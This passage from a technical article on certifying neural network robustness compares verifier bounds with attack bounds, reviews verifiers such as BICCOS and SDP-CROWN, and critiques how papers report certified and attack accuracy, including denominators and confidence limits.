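The theorem rules out tighter bounds only for methods that relax each layer separately. Salman and colleagues noted that semidefinite relaxations and some tighter integer-programming formulations are outside their framework, and that the barrier matters less when training adapts the network to the verifier. Later verifiers overcame the barrier in three ways.

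Semidefinite constraints link the values of different units. For the adversarially trained network in the table at ε = 0.1, SDP-FO certified 79.2% of 500 test images, about twice the share that any layer-wise method can prove, and PGD gave an upper bound of 84.0%. For the ordinarily trained network at ε = 0.05, SDP-FO certified 28.0%, against 2.05% for the best layer-wise bound. The 2020 paper also lists a certified accuracy of 34.4% for the exact search on the adversarially trained network. This appears to be the 34.37% error from Salman and colleagues, reported as accuracy by mistake. The certified accuracy should be 65.6%, so SDP-FO's advantage over the exact search is about 14 points instead of 45.

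Branch and bound overcomes the barrier because each split removes one unit's triangle relaxation. The barrier still limits the bound on each subproblem, but that limit rises as the search continues. This works only if the verifier can bound many subproblems quickly, and β-CROWN does this faster than linear programming solvers.

Cutting planes constrain several units at once. For example, once BICCOS has verified the case where units 1 and 3 are both off, it excludes that case with the constraint s₁ + s₃ ≥ 1, where s is 1 for a unit that is on and 0 for one that is off. This constraint is little use in the same search tree, because the other branches from the splits on those two units already satisfy it. Zhou and colleagues therefore try to shorten it. If unit 3 being off is enough for the proof, the constraint becomes s₃ = 1, which also helps in branches that have not yet split on that unit.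 They also start several search trees with different splits, so that a constraint found in one can help in the others.

### Perturbations measured in the ℓ2 norm

A verifier that nearly closes the gap under one norm may leave a large gap under another. On the CIFAR-10 version of CNN-A-Adv, BICCOS leaves a gap of 1 percentage point under the ℓ∞ norm at 2/255. Under the ℓ2 norm at 32/255, it certifies 13.5% against an attack accuracy of 63.5%, a gap of 50 points. In their paper on affine-image propagation, Chiu and colleagues identify two sources of looseness in existing ℓ2 verifiers and propose a new version of SDP-CROWN that reduces both.

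The first is geometric loss, which arises when a verifier encloses the values entering a layer in a shape that is too large. For example, let x₁ and x₂ be two inputs whose distance from the origin is at most 1, and let

z₁ = x₁ + 0.1x₂

z₂ = x₁ − 0.1x₂

margin = 0.5 − ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂)

z₁ − z₂ equals 0.2x₂, so it never exceeds 0.2, and the margin is always at least 0.3. But z₁ and z₂ each range from about −1 to 1. A verifier that encloses them in a box has to include the point z₁ = 1, z₂ = −1, where the margin is −0.5, so it can't prove that the margin is always positive.

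The original SDP-CROWN also uses an ellipse whose axes line up with z₁ and z₂. That doesn't help here, because the ellipse must contain (1, 1), which the input (1, 0) produces, and by symmetry it then contains (1, −1). The new verifier instead keeps the tilted ellipse that the weights produce from the input disc. In later layers it does the same with the shape from the previous layer, so any excess in that shape remains.

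The second source is functional loss. Even with a good shape, the verifier has to replace the ReLU layer with a linear bound, which may be looser than the shape allows. Suppose a unit's input z lies between −1 and 1, so the upper line of its triangle is 0.5z + 0.5. If a tighter shape restricts z to at least −0.5, the verifier can't lower this line without changing its slope, because the line touches the ReLU at z = 1. The line (2z + 1)/3, with a slope of 2/3, is valid on the smaller range and lowers the upper bound at z = 0 from 1/2 to 1/3. The original SDP-CROWN took its slopes from α-CROWN, which chooses them for a box. The new version optimises the slope and the offset together.

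Keeping the tilted shape requires a large matrix to have no negative eigenvalues, which would be too slow to check exactly at every step. Chiu and colleagues instead require that, after rescaling, the diagonal entry in each row be at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries. This condition is stricter but easier to check, and any matrix that meets it has no negative eigenvalues, so the bound stays sound. The bound loses the least tightness when the off-diagonal entries are small, as they often are for convolutional layers, where each unit interacts only with its neighbours.

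They tested the verifier on five networks whose training did not limit their Lipschitz constants. "Best earlier" is the highest certified accuracy from any of the existing verifiers they ran, and each branch-and-bound run had a limit of 150 seconds per image:

| Network | ℓ2 radius | Best earlier | New verifier | With branch and bound | Attack | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.15 | 42.0% | 69.0% | 86.5% | 98.0% | 11.5 |
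| MNIST, adversarial | 0.25 | 33.0% | 90.5% | 96.5% | 98.5% | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 8/255 | 34.5% | 51.5% | 61.5% | 75.5% | 14.0 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv | 32/255 | 13.5% | 39.5% | 49.0% | 63.5% | 14.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv-4 | 32/255 | 14.5% | 37.5% | 42.0% | 53.0% | 11.0 |

The largest improvement is on the adversarially trained MNIST network, where the gap fell from 65.5 points to 2. The radius is small enough that PGD found no adversarial examples for the correctly classified images, so almost all the images in the earlier gap were robust. The CIFAR-10 gaps are harder to interpret because the upper bounds come from PGD alone, and a stronger suite of attacks might lower those bounds.

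Two of the five networks had only ordinary training. The verifier certified 61.5% of images for the one trained on CIFAR-10, so a network can have substantial provable robustness without robust training. However, the ℓ2 ball was small, with a radius of 8/255, a quarter of the radius used for the two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks.

Chiu and colleagues also tested nine networks trained to have small Lipschitz constants. Branch and bound left a gap of 0 to 2 points on these networks, compared with 3 to 10 points for the best existing verifier in their comparison. Multiplying the layer norms gives Lipschitz constants between 0.79 and 5.13 for the nine networks and between 325 and 1,132 for the five in the table. The simple Lipschitz certificate certifies up to 77.5% of images on the nine, but none on any of the five because their constants are so large.

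### Larger networks from the verification competition

The benchmarks of the annual verification competition include much larger networks. Zhou and colleagues give sizes between 14.4 and 31.6 million parameters for those on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. In the 2024 sets, each with 200 instances, the results were:

| Set | Proved by β-CROWN | Proved by BICCOS | Upper bound | Undecided after BICCOS |
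|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-100 | 119 | 125 | 168 | 43 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 135 | 140 | 157 | 17 |

BICCOS proved a lower bound of 62.5% on CIFAR-100, where the upper bound was 84.0%, and 70.0% on Tiny ImageNet, where the upper bound was 78.5%. These results were only 3 and 2.5 points higher than β-CROWN's, compared with a gain of 7 points on CNN-B-Adv. GCP-CROWN did no better than β-CROWN on either dataset, because the integer-programming solver that supplies its cutting planes does not scale to networks of this size.

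These percentages are shares of instances selected by the benchmark's designers, so they are not the same as certified accuracy and attack accuracy on a test set. On the ordinary TinyImageNet test set, the adversarially trained teacher described earlier had an attack accuracy of only 33.16% at 1/255. Suppose a classifier gets 60% of its test images right and the designers draw their instances at random from those. If 62.5% of the instances were proved robust and 84.0% withstood attack, the certified accuracy would be 37.5% and the attack accuracy about 50.4%, a gap of 12.9 points instead of 21.5.

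Other kinds of selection can also distort the gap. Leaving out images that a fast verifier proves at once makes the gap look wider than it is on the full test set, while leaving out those that no tool could settle in time makes it look narrower. In a small set, a single instance can also change the gap noticeably. BICCOS proved 26 of the 30 instances in an older set called oval22, but the paper gives the upper bound as 29 instances in one table and 90%, or 27 instances, in another, so either three instances or one were left undecided.

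### Networks with no useful lower bound

An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so without a verifier's result the lower bound stays at zero. For example, one CIFAR-10 network from RobustBench still classified 67.07% of inputs correctly under 17 combined attacks. From the attacks alone, its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 67.07%.

A single certified image puts the lower bound above zero, but on a test set of 10,000 that is a certified accuracy of only 0.01%. A useful bound therefore matters more than a nonzero one. A reported zero may also come from very few images. If a verifier proves none of ten randomly chosen images robust, it could still prove up to about 26% of the whole test set robust, at 95% confidence.

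The verifiers with the narrowest gaps have mostly been tested on small networks. Zhou and colleagues test networks with up to 31.6 million parameters, and Chiu and colleagues test only MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, so neither evaluation covers full-size ImageNet classifiers or large language models. The affine-image verifier also supports only ReLU networks, whereas language models use other operations, such as softmax in their attention layers. The exact BERT results described earlier avoided this problem because the encoder left few enough inputs to test one by one.

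Lipschitz certificates take little enough computation to use on ImageNet, as BRONet shows, but they depend on an architecture that keeps the Lipschitz constant small. For the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network above, the product of the layer norms is 325. Certifying an image at an ℓ2 radius of 8/255 could then require a margin of up to √2 · 325 · 8/255, or about 14.4, whereas a margin of 0.044 would be enough with a constant of 1.

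Randomised smoothing is another way to obtain certificates for large networks. It adds random noise to many copies of an input and predicts the class that the network chooses most often. Salman and colleagues describe its certificates as holding with high probability, whereas the verifiers above provide deterministic bounds. The certificates also apply only to the smoothed classifier, so a certified accuracy of 60% for that classifier would leave the lower bound for the original network, run once without noise, at zero.

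## Reporting the interval and comparing models

A pair such as "49.0% certified, 63.5% under attack" means little unless the reader knows how many images it covers, who chose them and how long the verifier ran. The annual verification competition specifies some of these details. Ladner and colleagues define each problem as a network, a specification and a timeout, and the organisers run every tool on hardware of equal cost. A report on robust accuracy needs the same details, along with the attacks used and four counts.

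### What a complete report contains

As in the earlier worked example, the four counts are the numbers of inputs misclassified without perturbation, broken by an attack, proved robust, and left undecided. They add up to the sample size, and a reader can use them to calculate accuracies, error rates or attack success rates without guessing at information that percentages omit.

Here is a filled-in report for an invented network:

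| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Network | Seven-layer CNN, single precision, normalisation included in the saved file |
| Perturbation set | ℓ∞, ε = 2/255 on pixels from 0 to 1, valid pixel values only |
| Inputs | 200 images drawn at random from the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, none used for training or tuning |
| Misclassified unperturbed | 40 |
| Broken by an attack | 33 |
| Proved robust | 98 |
| Undecided | 29 |
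| Certified accuracy | 98/200 = 49.0% |
| Attack accuracy | (98 + 29)/200 = 63.5% |
| Soundness check | Verifier also run on the 33 broken images, none certified |
| Verifier | α,β-CROWN, commit 4f2a91c, configuration file attached |
| Time limit | 300 s per image, covering all nine rival classes |
| Hardware | One NVIDIA L4 GPU, 8 CPU cores |
| Attacks | AutoAttack, then 100-step PGD on the margin with 20 restarts |
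| 95% limits for new images | 42% to 70% |

Papers often omit the verifier's time limit. In the comparison of verifiers by Zhou and colleagues, the MN-BaB results had three times the limit of most others, and a note marks PRIMA's limit as undocumented, so readers can't tell how much a longer run would have helped PRIMA.

A hardware description needs more than the name of the graphics card. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, modelled their setup on the competition's but had no V100 GPU, so they used a quarter of a newer H100, which gave similar single-precision speed. They also found that the competition script for α,β-CROWN used only one of the machine's eight CPU cores.

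The choice of images can change both bounds. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) compares its results for the CIFAR-10 network CNN-B-Adv with earlier results, and warns that the two sets of test images differ. The upper bound is 62% on its own images and 65% on the earlier set, which suggests that the earlier images were slightly easier. Chiu and colleagues use the first 200 test images, which anyone can look up. An evaluator who draws images at random should publish the images' index numbers.

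Some counterexamples are too close to the violation threshold to be decisive. In 2026 the competition accepted only inputs that met the specification exactly, and recomputed their outputs with a fixed version of the software. If an output fell short of a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool kept its points, but the organisers did not use the result to overturn another tool's proof. A report can likewise leave such an input undecided unless a verifier proves it robust.

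### Comparing two networks

Write L for certified accuracy, U for attack accuracy and R for true robust accuracy. If networks A and B face the same inputs and the same perturbation set, then

L_A − U_B ≤ R_A − R_B ≤ U_A − L_B

The difference in robust accuracy, A minus B, is smallest when A is at the bottom of its interval and B is at the top of its own, and largest in the reverse case. A is certainly more robust on these inputs if its lower bound L_A exceeds B's upper bound U_B. The width of the range of possible differences is the sum of the gaps between each network's bounds, so one network with a wide gap can make the comparison useless. Comparing verdicts image by image doesn't narrow the range, because the limits for the individual images add up to the same totals.

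Two pairs of CIFAR-10 networks from CTBench show the rule at work:

| Comparison | Smallest difference | Largest difference |
|---|---:|---:|
| IBP minus CROWN-IBP, 8/255 | 35.28 − 32.77 = 2.51 | 35.48 − 32.59 = 2.89 |
| MTL-IBP minus PGD-trained, 2/255 | 64.41 − 72.41 = −8.00 | 67.69 − 0 = 67.69 |

At 8/255, the IBP network is more robust than the CROWN-IBP network by 2.51 to 2.89 points, whatever the status of the undecided images.

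At 2/255, these figures don't establish which network is more robust. MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is about 64 points higher, but the PGD-trained network's attack accuracy is 4.72 points higher. The PGD-trained network could be up to 8 points more robust, or MTL-IBP could be far more robust. If the MTL-IBP bounds stay the same, attacks would have to break at least 801 more of the PGD-trained network's 7,241 unbroken images to show that MTL-IBP is more robust. A verifier would have to prove at least 6,770 of those 7,241 images robust to show that the PGD-trained network is more robust.

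### From networks to training methods

The comparison rule ranks two particular networks, but a claim that one training method is better than another also has to allow for the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training images. Mao and colleagues trained each method with three seeds. At 8/255, certified accuracy averaged 34.99% for IBP, with a standard deviation of 0.28 points, and 32.49% for CROWN-IBP, with a standard deviation of 0.18. IBP's 2.5-point advantage is much larger than the variation between seeds. At 2/255, MTL-IBP averaged 64.00% and STAPS 63.96%, so MTL-IBP's 0.20-point lead in the main results is almost no evidence that it is the better method.

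Le and Cao found much greater variation. They trained ten small residual networks on MNIST with ordinary training, changing only the seed, and stopped each at about 99.4% accuracy. At ε = 0.007, α,β-CROWN certified 54.3% of 100 test images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points across seeds. They used the same images for every network, so the choice of images can't explain the spread.

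Le and Cao compare this standard deviation with the gains claimed in eleven papers on certified robustness, none of which reported confidence intervals. The largest gain was 9.85 points. But seeds matter much less for networks trained to be verified, where the standard deviations in CTBench never exceed 0.68 points. Le and Cao also don't report accuracy under attack, so their networks may differ mainly in how easy they are to verify. That seems plausible at such a small radius, since an ordinarily trained MNIST network described earlier kept about 90% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.02.

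Reporting the best seed is a mistake even when the variation is small. Mao and colleagues say the earlier results they compare with are the best of three seeds. If results follow a normal distribution, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. SABR's standard deviation at 8/255 is 0.62 points, so reporting the best of three adds about half a point, which is more than the gap between most of the methods at that radius.

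### Confidence limits for new images

The bounds of 49.0% and 63.5% in the sample report hold for its 200 images. To extend them to all images from the same source, the evaluator has to account for sampling error in each bound.

Over the whole population, the verifier would prove some share of images robust and the attacks would fail on some larger share, with true robust accuracy between the two. A sample of 200 may happen to contain too many images that are easy to prove, or too few that resist attack. The report therefore needs a lower confidence limit for certified accuracy c and an upper one for attack accuracy a:

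lower limit = c − 1.96 · √(c(1 − c)/n) = 0.490 − 1.96 · 0.0353 = 0.421

upper limit = a + 1.96 · √(a(1 − a)/n) = 0.635 + 1.96 · 0.0340 = 0.702

Each limit fails in about 2.5% of samples, so the chance that either fails is at most about 5%. With roughly 95% confidence, robust accuracy over the population is between 42% and 70%.

It would be wrong to report a single margin of error around the midpoint, because that treats the midpoint as a measured accuracy and leaves out the uncertainty from the 29 undecided images. The result would be 56.25% ± 6.9 points, or 49.4% to 63.1%, which is narrower than the interval for the 200 images themselves.

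The formulas above rely on a normal approximation, which is inaccurate when a count is close to zero or to the sample size. If a verifier proves all of ten images robust, the first formula gives a lower limit of 100%, while an exact binomial calculation gives about 69%. Mangal and colleagues point to Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any sample size but gives wider intervals. Its margin is √(ln 40 / 2n), or 9.6 points for 200 images, so the interval becomes 39.4% to 73.1%.

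Randomised smoothing adds another source of error because each certificate has a small chance of being false. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) uses this failure rate to derive a lower confidence limit for the share of test images on which the smoothed classifier is both correct and robust. This limit covers only the randomness of the certificates, so a claim about new images must also allow for the sampling of test images.

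To compare networks, the evaluator puts a confidence limit on each end of the range of differences. If the 10,000 images behind the IBP and CROWN-IBP figures were a fresh random sample, the range of 2.51 to 2.89 points would widen to about 1.2 to 4.2 points. This treats the two networks' results as independent, but networks tend to fail on the same images, so using the per-image differences should give a narrower range.

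### Why tuning images cannot support the claim

CTBench chose its training settings by their results on the test set, so those 10,000 images influenced the choice of network. Confidence limits assume that they did not. Suppose a researcher trains 20 equally robust networks, tests them all on the same 200 images and publishes the one with the highest certified accuracy. The lower limit for any one network is too high 2.5% of the time. If the 20 results were independent, the winner's lower limit would be too high about 40% of the time (1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 0.40). Results on shared images are usually correlated, which reduces the problem without removing it.

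Le and Cao make the same objection to choosing the best seed after verification. They split their 100 images into halves and checked whether the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. On MNIST the correlation was at least 96.6%. On Mars photographs, where the task is to detect frost, it fell as low as 31.1% at one radius, so a seed's result on the first 50 images was a poor guide to its result on the next 50.

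The evaluator should tune on validation images, freeze the network and evaluation settings, and then run the verifier and attacks on images that were not used to make those choices. If that is no longer possible, the evaluator should report the two bounds for the tested images only, without confidence limits.

### Which bound serves which decision

Suppose a buyer requires a robust accuracy of at least 60% on the CIFAR-10 test set at 2/255. The MTL-IBP network meets the requirement because its certified accuracy is 64.41%. The IBP network fails because its attack accuracy is 56.10%, and the buyer could reject it without running a verifier. The buyer can't tell whether the PGD-trained network meets the requirement because its bounds are 0% and 72.41%.

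A guarantee must be based on the lower bound. Mangal and colleagues prove that certified accuracy over a population is a lower bound on accuracy against any adversary who stays within the radius, provided that changes that small never alter an image's true class. If a decision needs only a guarantee, the evaluator can assign the whole 5% risk of error to the lower limit by replacing 1.96 with 1.645, which raises that limit from 42.1% to 43.2% in the sample report.

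Even a high certified accuracy doesn't show which future inputs are safe. Mangal and colleagues describe checking this by running the verifier on each input as it arrives and declining to answer if it finds no proof. This needs a very fast verifier, such as one based on a Lipschitz constant.

The gap helps in deciding where to use more computation. In the sample report, the interval for new images is 28 points wide, with 14.5 points from undecided images and 13.6 from sampling error. Testing all 10,000 images with similar results would cut the sampling error to about 2 points but leave the gap at about 14.5. If the network must be robust on at least 60% of the 200 images, showing that it passes would require proofs for 22 of the 29 undecided images, and showing that it fails would require successful attacks on 8 of them.

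Saved margins can help in choosing which tool to try next. For each undecided image, the true smallest margin lies between the verifier's lower bound and the smallest margin that an attack found. An image with bounds of −0.02 and 0.9 is a good candidate for a longer verifier run, while one with bounds of −0.9 and 0.02 is a good candidate for a stronger attack. Chiu and colleagues plot averages of these two margins against the radius. They note that verification is worth attempting only where the attack's margin is positive, because at larger radii the attack has already succeeded.

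### Reporting a single number

Some researchers have good reasons to prefer a single figure. Leaderboards need a ranking, and a user who can accept only proved inputs has no use for undecided ones. Mao and colleagues call certified accuracy the main metric for certified training and include attack accuracy "for reference". For large networks that no verifier can handle, attack accuracy is the only informative figure. Verification is also slow; certifying the MTL-IBP network at 2/255 took about 75 hours.

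But certified accuracy also depends on the verifier, as Maleki and colleagues point out. The MTL-IBP network's certified accuracy with interval bounds is 0.62%, and a reader who sees only that figure can't tell whether the network is fragile or the verifier is loose. Its attack accuracy of 67.69% shows that the network may be much more robust than the verifier could prove. An attack run usually adds little time to 75 hours of verification, and it also checks the verifier for false proofs.

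A leaderboard can rank networks by certified accuracy and list attack accuracy in the next column. If nobody has run a verifier on a network, the leaderboard should list its certified accuracy as 0% and note that verification has not been attempted.

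## How papers have confused the two numbers

A paper can compute both bounds correctly and still confuse them. Often only the wording is loose, and a reader can still interpret a number by checking how it was computed. In other cases the confusion leads to a conclusion that the results don't support. Both problems occur in careful papers, which usually explain their methods well enough for a reader to notice.

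### One name for several quantities

Authors use "robust accuracy" for the true value and for both bounds. Li and colleagues use it in all three ways in their survey. When they describe verification as "providing the lower bound of robust accuracy", they mean the true value. The "robust accuracy under empirical attack" in their experiments is the attack accuracy. They also write that on ImageNet only methods for smoothed classifiers "can provide non-zero robust accuracy", where they mean certified accuracy. They had found that no verifier could prove anything useful about an ordinary ImageNet classifier, but their wording literally means that every image has an adversarial example for such a classifier.

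The same survey reports that a new certification method "improves the MNIST robust accuracy from 50.7% to 60.0%". Both figures are for the same smoothed classifier at a radius of 12/255, and only the method of calculating the certificate differs. The lower bound rose by 9.3 points, but the true robust accuracy did not change. The table gives both figures as certified accuracies, so the quoted sentence is loosely worded. Readers can check such claims by seeing whether the network changed, because robust accuracy cannot improve when only the verifier or the attack changes.

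Papers also use the word "empirical" for both numbers. Mangal and colleagues use "empirical robust accuracy" in the usual way, for the attack accuracy, but they also write "empirical Verified Robust Accuracy" for the certified accuracy on a test set, as opposed to its expected value over all inputs. Maleki and colleagues use "empirical robust accuracy" for the certified share, because they can observe that share but cannot observe which of the unproved inputs are robust. They then shorten the term to "robust accuracy" for convenience.

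This figure is 36% for their gradient-trained MNIST network at ε = 0.25. A reader who assumed the usual meaning would take it for an upper bound and conclude that at least 64% of the images are not robust, when the attack had broken only 58%.

Mao and colleagues define adversarial accuracy as "the ratio of adversarially robust samples in the dataset", which is the true robust accuracy, but they measure it with attacks. For the MTL-IBP network at 2/255, this overstates the true value by at most 3.28 points. For the PGD-trained network, the error could be as much as 72 points, because the verifier proved almost no samples robust. Readers can't tell from the definition which bound a number is, so it is safer to check whether an attack or a verifier produced it.

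Zhang and Sun write that robustness "can be overestimated by attack success rate". They mean the failure rate, which they name correctly earlier in the paper. In the example with 1,000 inputs, the attacks succeeded on 230, so the success rate is 23%, which cannot overestimate a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The mistake is easy to spot because a success rate rises as attacks improve, while an upper bound on robust accuracy should fall. The failure rate over all 1,000 inputs, 77%, is a valid upper bound. It is looser than the attack accuracy of 65% because it includes the 120 inputs that the network misclassifies without an attack.

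Their paper also gives an "upper bound" of 67.49% on certified robust accuracy for CIFAR-10. This is an estimate of the best result any classifier could achieve, given that some images could plausibly belong to more than one class, and it is unrelated to attacks. They compare it with 62.84%, the best certified accuracy they list for existing methods. These two numbers do not bound the robust accuracy of any particular network, although they look like a pair of bounds.

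Confusing error with accuracy can mislead readers more than a vague name does. As described earlier, the SDP-FO paper appears to make this mistake, understating the exact search's certified accuracy by about 31 percentage points.

### Calling an unproved input non-robust

Li and colleagues tested their verifiers on 100 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255. According to the table's caption, an image counts as "non-robust" if the verifier fails or takes longer than 60 seconds. Elsewhere they describe timeouts more accurately as "not verified". They explain that the time limit favours efficient, practical verifiers, and that even with the limit the experiments took about two and a half months.

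These are the results for three of the networks:

| Network and training | Unperturbed accuracy | Proved by exact search | Proved by intervals | Attack accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CNN-C, CROWN-IBP | 46% | 0% | 38% | 40% |
| CNN-D, CROWN-IBP | 46% | 0% | 28% | 31% |
| CNN-D, adversarial | 66% | 0% | 0% | 41% |

For CNN-C, interval propagation proved 38 images robust, while the exact search proved none within the time limit. The caption's rule labels those 38 images non-robust under the exact search, which is false. The label is especially misleading for a complete verifier, because readers may overlook the time limit and take the label as proof that an adversarial example exists.

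No verifier proved any image robust for the adversarially trained CNN-D, but 41 images survived the attack. The CROWN-IBP version has a lower bound of 28% and an upper bound of 31%, so it could be anywhere from 13 points less robust (28 − 41) to 31 points more robust (31 − 0). A reader who mistook the verified 0% for the adversarially trained version's robust accuracy would conclude that the CROWN-IBP version is at least 28 points more robust. Li and colleagues don't make this mistake, and they print the attack accuracy below the verifiers' results as an upper bound.

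Maleki and colleagues describe verifiers that "certify x as non-robust". Their verifiers are incomplete and cannot show that an input is non-robust. A failure to prove robustness may instead come from a loose relaxation, as the paper itself explains. The wording matters more when they explain why verification was faster at ε = 0.25 than at 0.2. They say that many inputs were "clearly non-robust", so the verifier could stop at the first rival class it failed to rule out.

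This is mostly right for the gradient-trained network. The combined verifiers could not prove 64% of the images robust, and PGD found adversarial examples for 58%, so at least nine in ten of the unproved images were non-robust. The same reasoning would fail for the semidefinite verifier alone, which left 78% unproved, including every image that the linear-programming verifier proved robust.

An input should be counted as non-robust only if someone has found a counterexample, which may be the unperturbed input itself. If a paper reports "certified" and "non-robust" shares that add up to 100% but reports no attack or other search for counterexamples, the "non-robust" share probably includes undecided inputs.

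### The wrong denominator

In the example with 1,000 inputs, the verifier proved 560 robust. Three percentages can describe this result:

| Denominator | Calculation | What it measures |
|---|---:|---|
| All inputs | 560/1,000 = 56.0% | Certified accuracy |
| Correctly classified inputs | 560/880 = 63.6% | How often a correct prediction is provably robust |
| Inputs that survive attack | 560/650 = 86.2% | How many of the surviving inputs the verifier can prove |

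Only the first figure is guaranteed to be a lower bound on robust accuracy. The second, 63.6%, is the easiest to mistake for one, and it makes the gap to the attack accuracy of 65% look like 1.4 points instead of 9. The third cannot be a lower bound here because it exceeds the attack accuracy. It is a reasonable measure of how well the verifier performs, but it also rises when the attack improves. If a stronger attack breaks another 30 inputs, the third figure becomes 560/620, or 90.3%, although the verifier has proved nothing new.

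Using the wrong denominator can also reverse a ranking. At 2/255, the MTL-IBP network in CTBench has a certified accuracy of 64.41%, compared with 55.99% for the IBP network. As a share of correctly classified images, the figures are 81.7% for MTL-IBP and 83.0% for IBP. As a share of images that survive attack, they are 95.2% and 99.8%. The IBP network ranks first on both of these measures because it classifies fewer images correctly and its bounds are closer together.

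Li and colleagues divide by all samples. Mangal and colleagues also divide by the whole test set, and count an input only if the network classifies it correctly and the verifier certifies it. None of the papers in this section clearly reports the second or third percentage as certified accuracy. However, Maleki and colleagues don't explain the denominator in one table, which covers ten images of the digit 8 at ε = 0.2 and gives "RA" (robust accuracy) values of 66.67%, 77.78% and 88.89%. These are ninths, but ten images can give only multiples of 10%. If they left out an image that should have counted as a failure, 77.78% should be 70%. Multiplying a percentage by the stated sample size often exposes this kind of problem, since the result should be close to a whole number.

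Each "RA" value in that table is the share of images for which the verifier ruled out one particular rival digit. It isn't a certified accuracy, because an image is certified only if the verifier rules out all nine. The certified share is therefore at most the lowest RA value, 66.67%, and could be much lower if the verifier failed on different images for different digits.

The numerator can be wrong too. Maleki and colleagues use the symbol y both for the label the network assigns and for the true class. If their code compares the network's label for each perturbed image with its label for the original image, a misclassified image counts as robust when its wrong label never changes. The effect would probably be small for the gradient-trained network, which misclassifies about 4% of the MNIST test set.

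### One network's proofs against another's attacks

Li and colleagues write that the best certified accuracies on CIFAR-10, about 68% at radius 2/255 and 40.06% at 8/255, are "far from" the "65%+ accuracy under strong attacks" of other networks. The attack figure is presumably for the larger radius, since 68% is more than 65%, so only the 40.06% is comparable with it.

Even at the same radius, the 25-point difference is between a lower bound for one network and an upper bound for another. Part of it may be a real difference in robustness. The rest could come from a loose verifier on the first network, missed adversarial examples on the second, or both. Li and colleagues correctly conclude that certified accuracy is still low, but the difference does not show that choosing a certifiable network lowers robust accuracy by 25 points. Estimating that effect would also require the first network's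 accuracy under attack and the second's certified accuracy.

### Certified accuracies from different verifiers

Mao and colleagues built CTBench because papers on certified training often compare their results with "quoted numbers" obtained with other verifiers and time limits. They attribute this practice to the amount of computation verification requires. The choice of verifier can change which network ranks first. In CTBench's results at 2/255, interval propagation gives the IBP network a much higher certified accuracy than the MTL-IBP network, but MN-BaB reverses the order.

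On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the best newer method beat IBP by 0.52 points in the published results and by 0.15 points under CTBench's equal conditions. Better training of the IBP network accounts for some of this change, so it can't all be due to the verifier.

CTBench's main table still compares new results with ones quoted from the literature. For CROWN-IBP at 2/255, certified accuracy rises 3.14 points, from the published 53.97% to 57.11%. Li and colleagues' leaderboard shows that the published figure came from a verifier based on linear relaxation. CTBench's network reaches 54.86% with CROWN-IBP's linear bounds and 57.11% with branch and bound. About 2.25 of the 3.14 points therefore seem to come from the stronger verifier, which leaves 0.89 for better training. Mao and colleagues write that their improvements over the literature prove "the effectiveness of our implementation". For CROWN-IBP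 at this radius, that claim is too strong, although they do list a fairer certification method among their changes.

Mangal and colleagues compare certified accuracies measured on different test sets and with different verifiers. They write that the best results from certified training "substantially surpass" those from verifying adversarially trained networks after training, and they cite the verification competition for the results on adversarially trained networks. They qualify this with "where comparable", which is needed because the competition's designers select the instances. The comparison supports their view that certified training makes networks easier to verify. It doesn't show that certified training makes them more robust, because an adversarially trained network may be robust on many images for which the verifier could not prove robustness.

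The method a paper compares against can matter as much as the verifier it uses. In what they call a preliminary study, Mao and colleagues compare their networks with one randomised-smoothing method, whose best certified accuracy at 2/255 is 51.98%. They conclude that this agrees with earlier work, where deterministic methods "dominate" under the ℓ∞ norm. But Li and colleagues' leaderboard had already listed 68.2% for an older smoothing method, above MTL-IBP's 64.41%. When Li and colleagues trained and tested a network with that older method, it reached 65.0% on 500 images, about level with MTL-IBP. The claim holds better at 8/255, where Li and colleagues' own smoothed network reached 25.4% and most of CTBench's certified-training networks are at about 35%. Even there, the figures aren't equivalent, because smoothing certificates are only probabilistic.

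### A zero from ten images

CTBench lists the certified accuracy of all its adversarially trained networks as "≈ 0" because, according to a footnote, the verifier proved none of the first ten images robust within 1,000 seconds each. As calculated earlier, proving none of ten random images robust is compatible with a certified accuracy of up to about 26%.

The time a full run takes helps explain the small sample. At 1,000 seconds per image, 10,000 images would take up to 116 days for each network. A hundred images would take up to 28 hours, and if the verifier proved none of them, that upper limit would fall to about 3%.

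The "≈ 0" is not deceptive, because the footnote states the sample size. But Mao and colleagues also describe these training methods as giving "good but uncertifiable adversarial robustness", which goes beyond their evidence. They showed only that one verifier failed on ten images under one time limit. Newer verifiers have proved about half of the tested CIFAR-10 images robust for several smaller adversarially trained networks, although this may not hold for CTBench's network, which has more than 10 million parameters.

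### Attack accuracies from different attacks

Mao and colleagues write that at large radii certified training "even gets better adversarial accuracy than PGD training". In their CIFAR-10 example at 8/255, the SABR network has an attack accuracy of 36.11%, compared with 35.93% for the PGD-trained network. In their MNIST example at ε = 0.3, the figures are 94.66% for TAPS and 93.83% for PGD training.

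However, the figures for the PGD-trained networks come from AutoAttack, while those for the others come from a combination of PGD and MN-BaB. Mao and colleagues found the combination slightly stronger on networks from certified training, so the difference puts SABR and TAPS at a slight disadvantage and doesn't explain their higher figures.

The CIFAR-10 comparison still doesn't establish which network is more robust. SABR leads by 18 images out of 10,000, but 77 of its images are undecided. If 19 of those were non-robust, its true robust accuracy would be 35.92%, just below the upper bound for the PGD-trained network. That network's true robust accuracy could also be much lower than its attack accuracy.

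On MNIST, the conclusion holds whichever attacks Mao and colleagues used. The TAPS network's certified accuracy of 93.95% exceeds the PGD-trained network's attack accuracy of 93.83%, so TAPS is more robust on this test set by at least 0.12 points. In this comparison they cite attack accuracy and don't mention the certified accuracy, which supports their claim better.

### How common the confusions are

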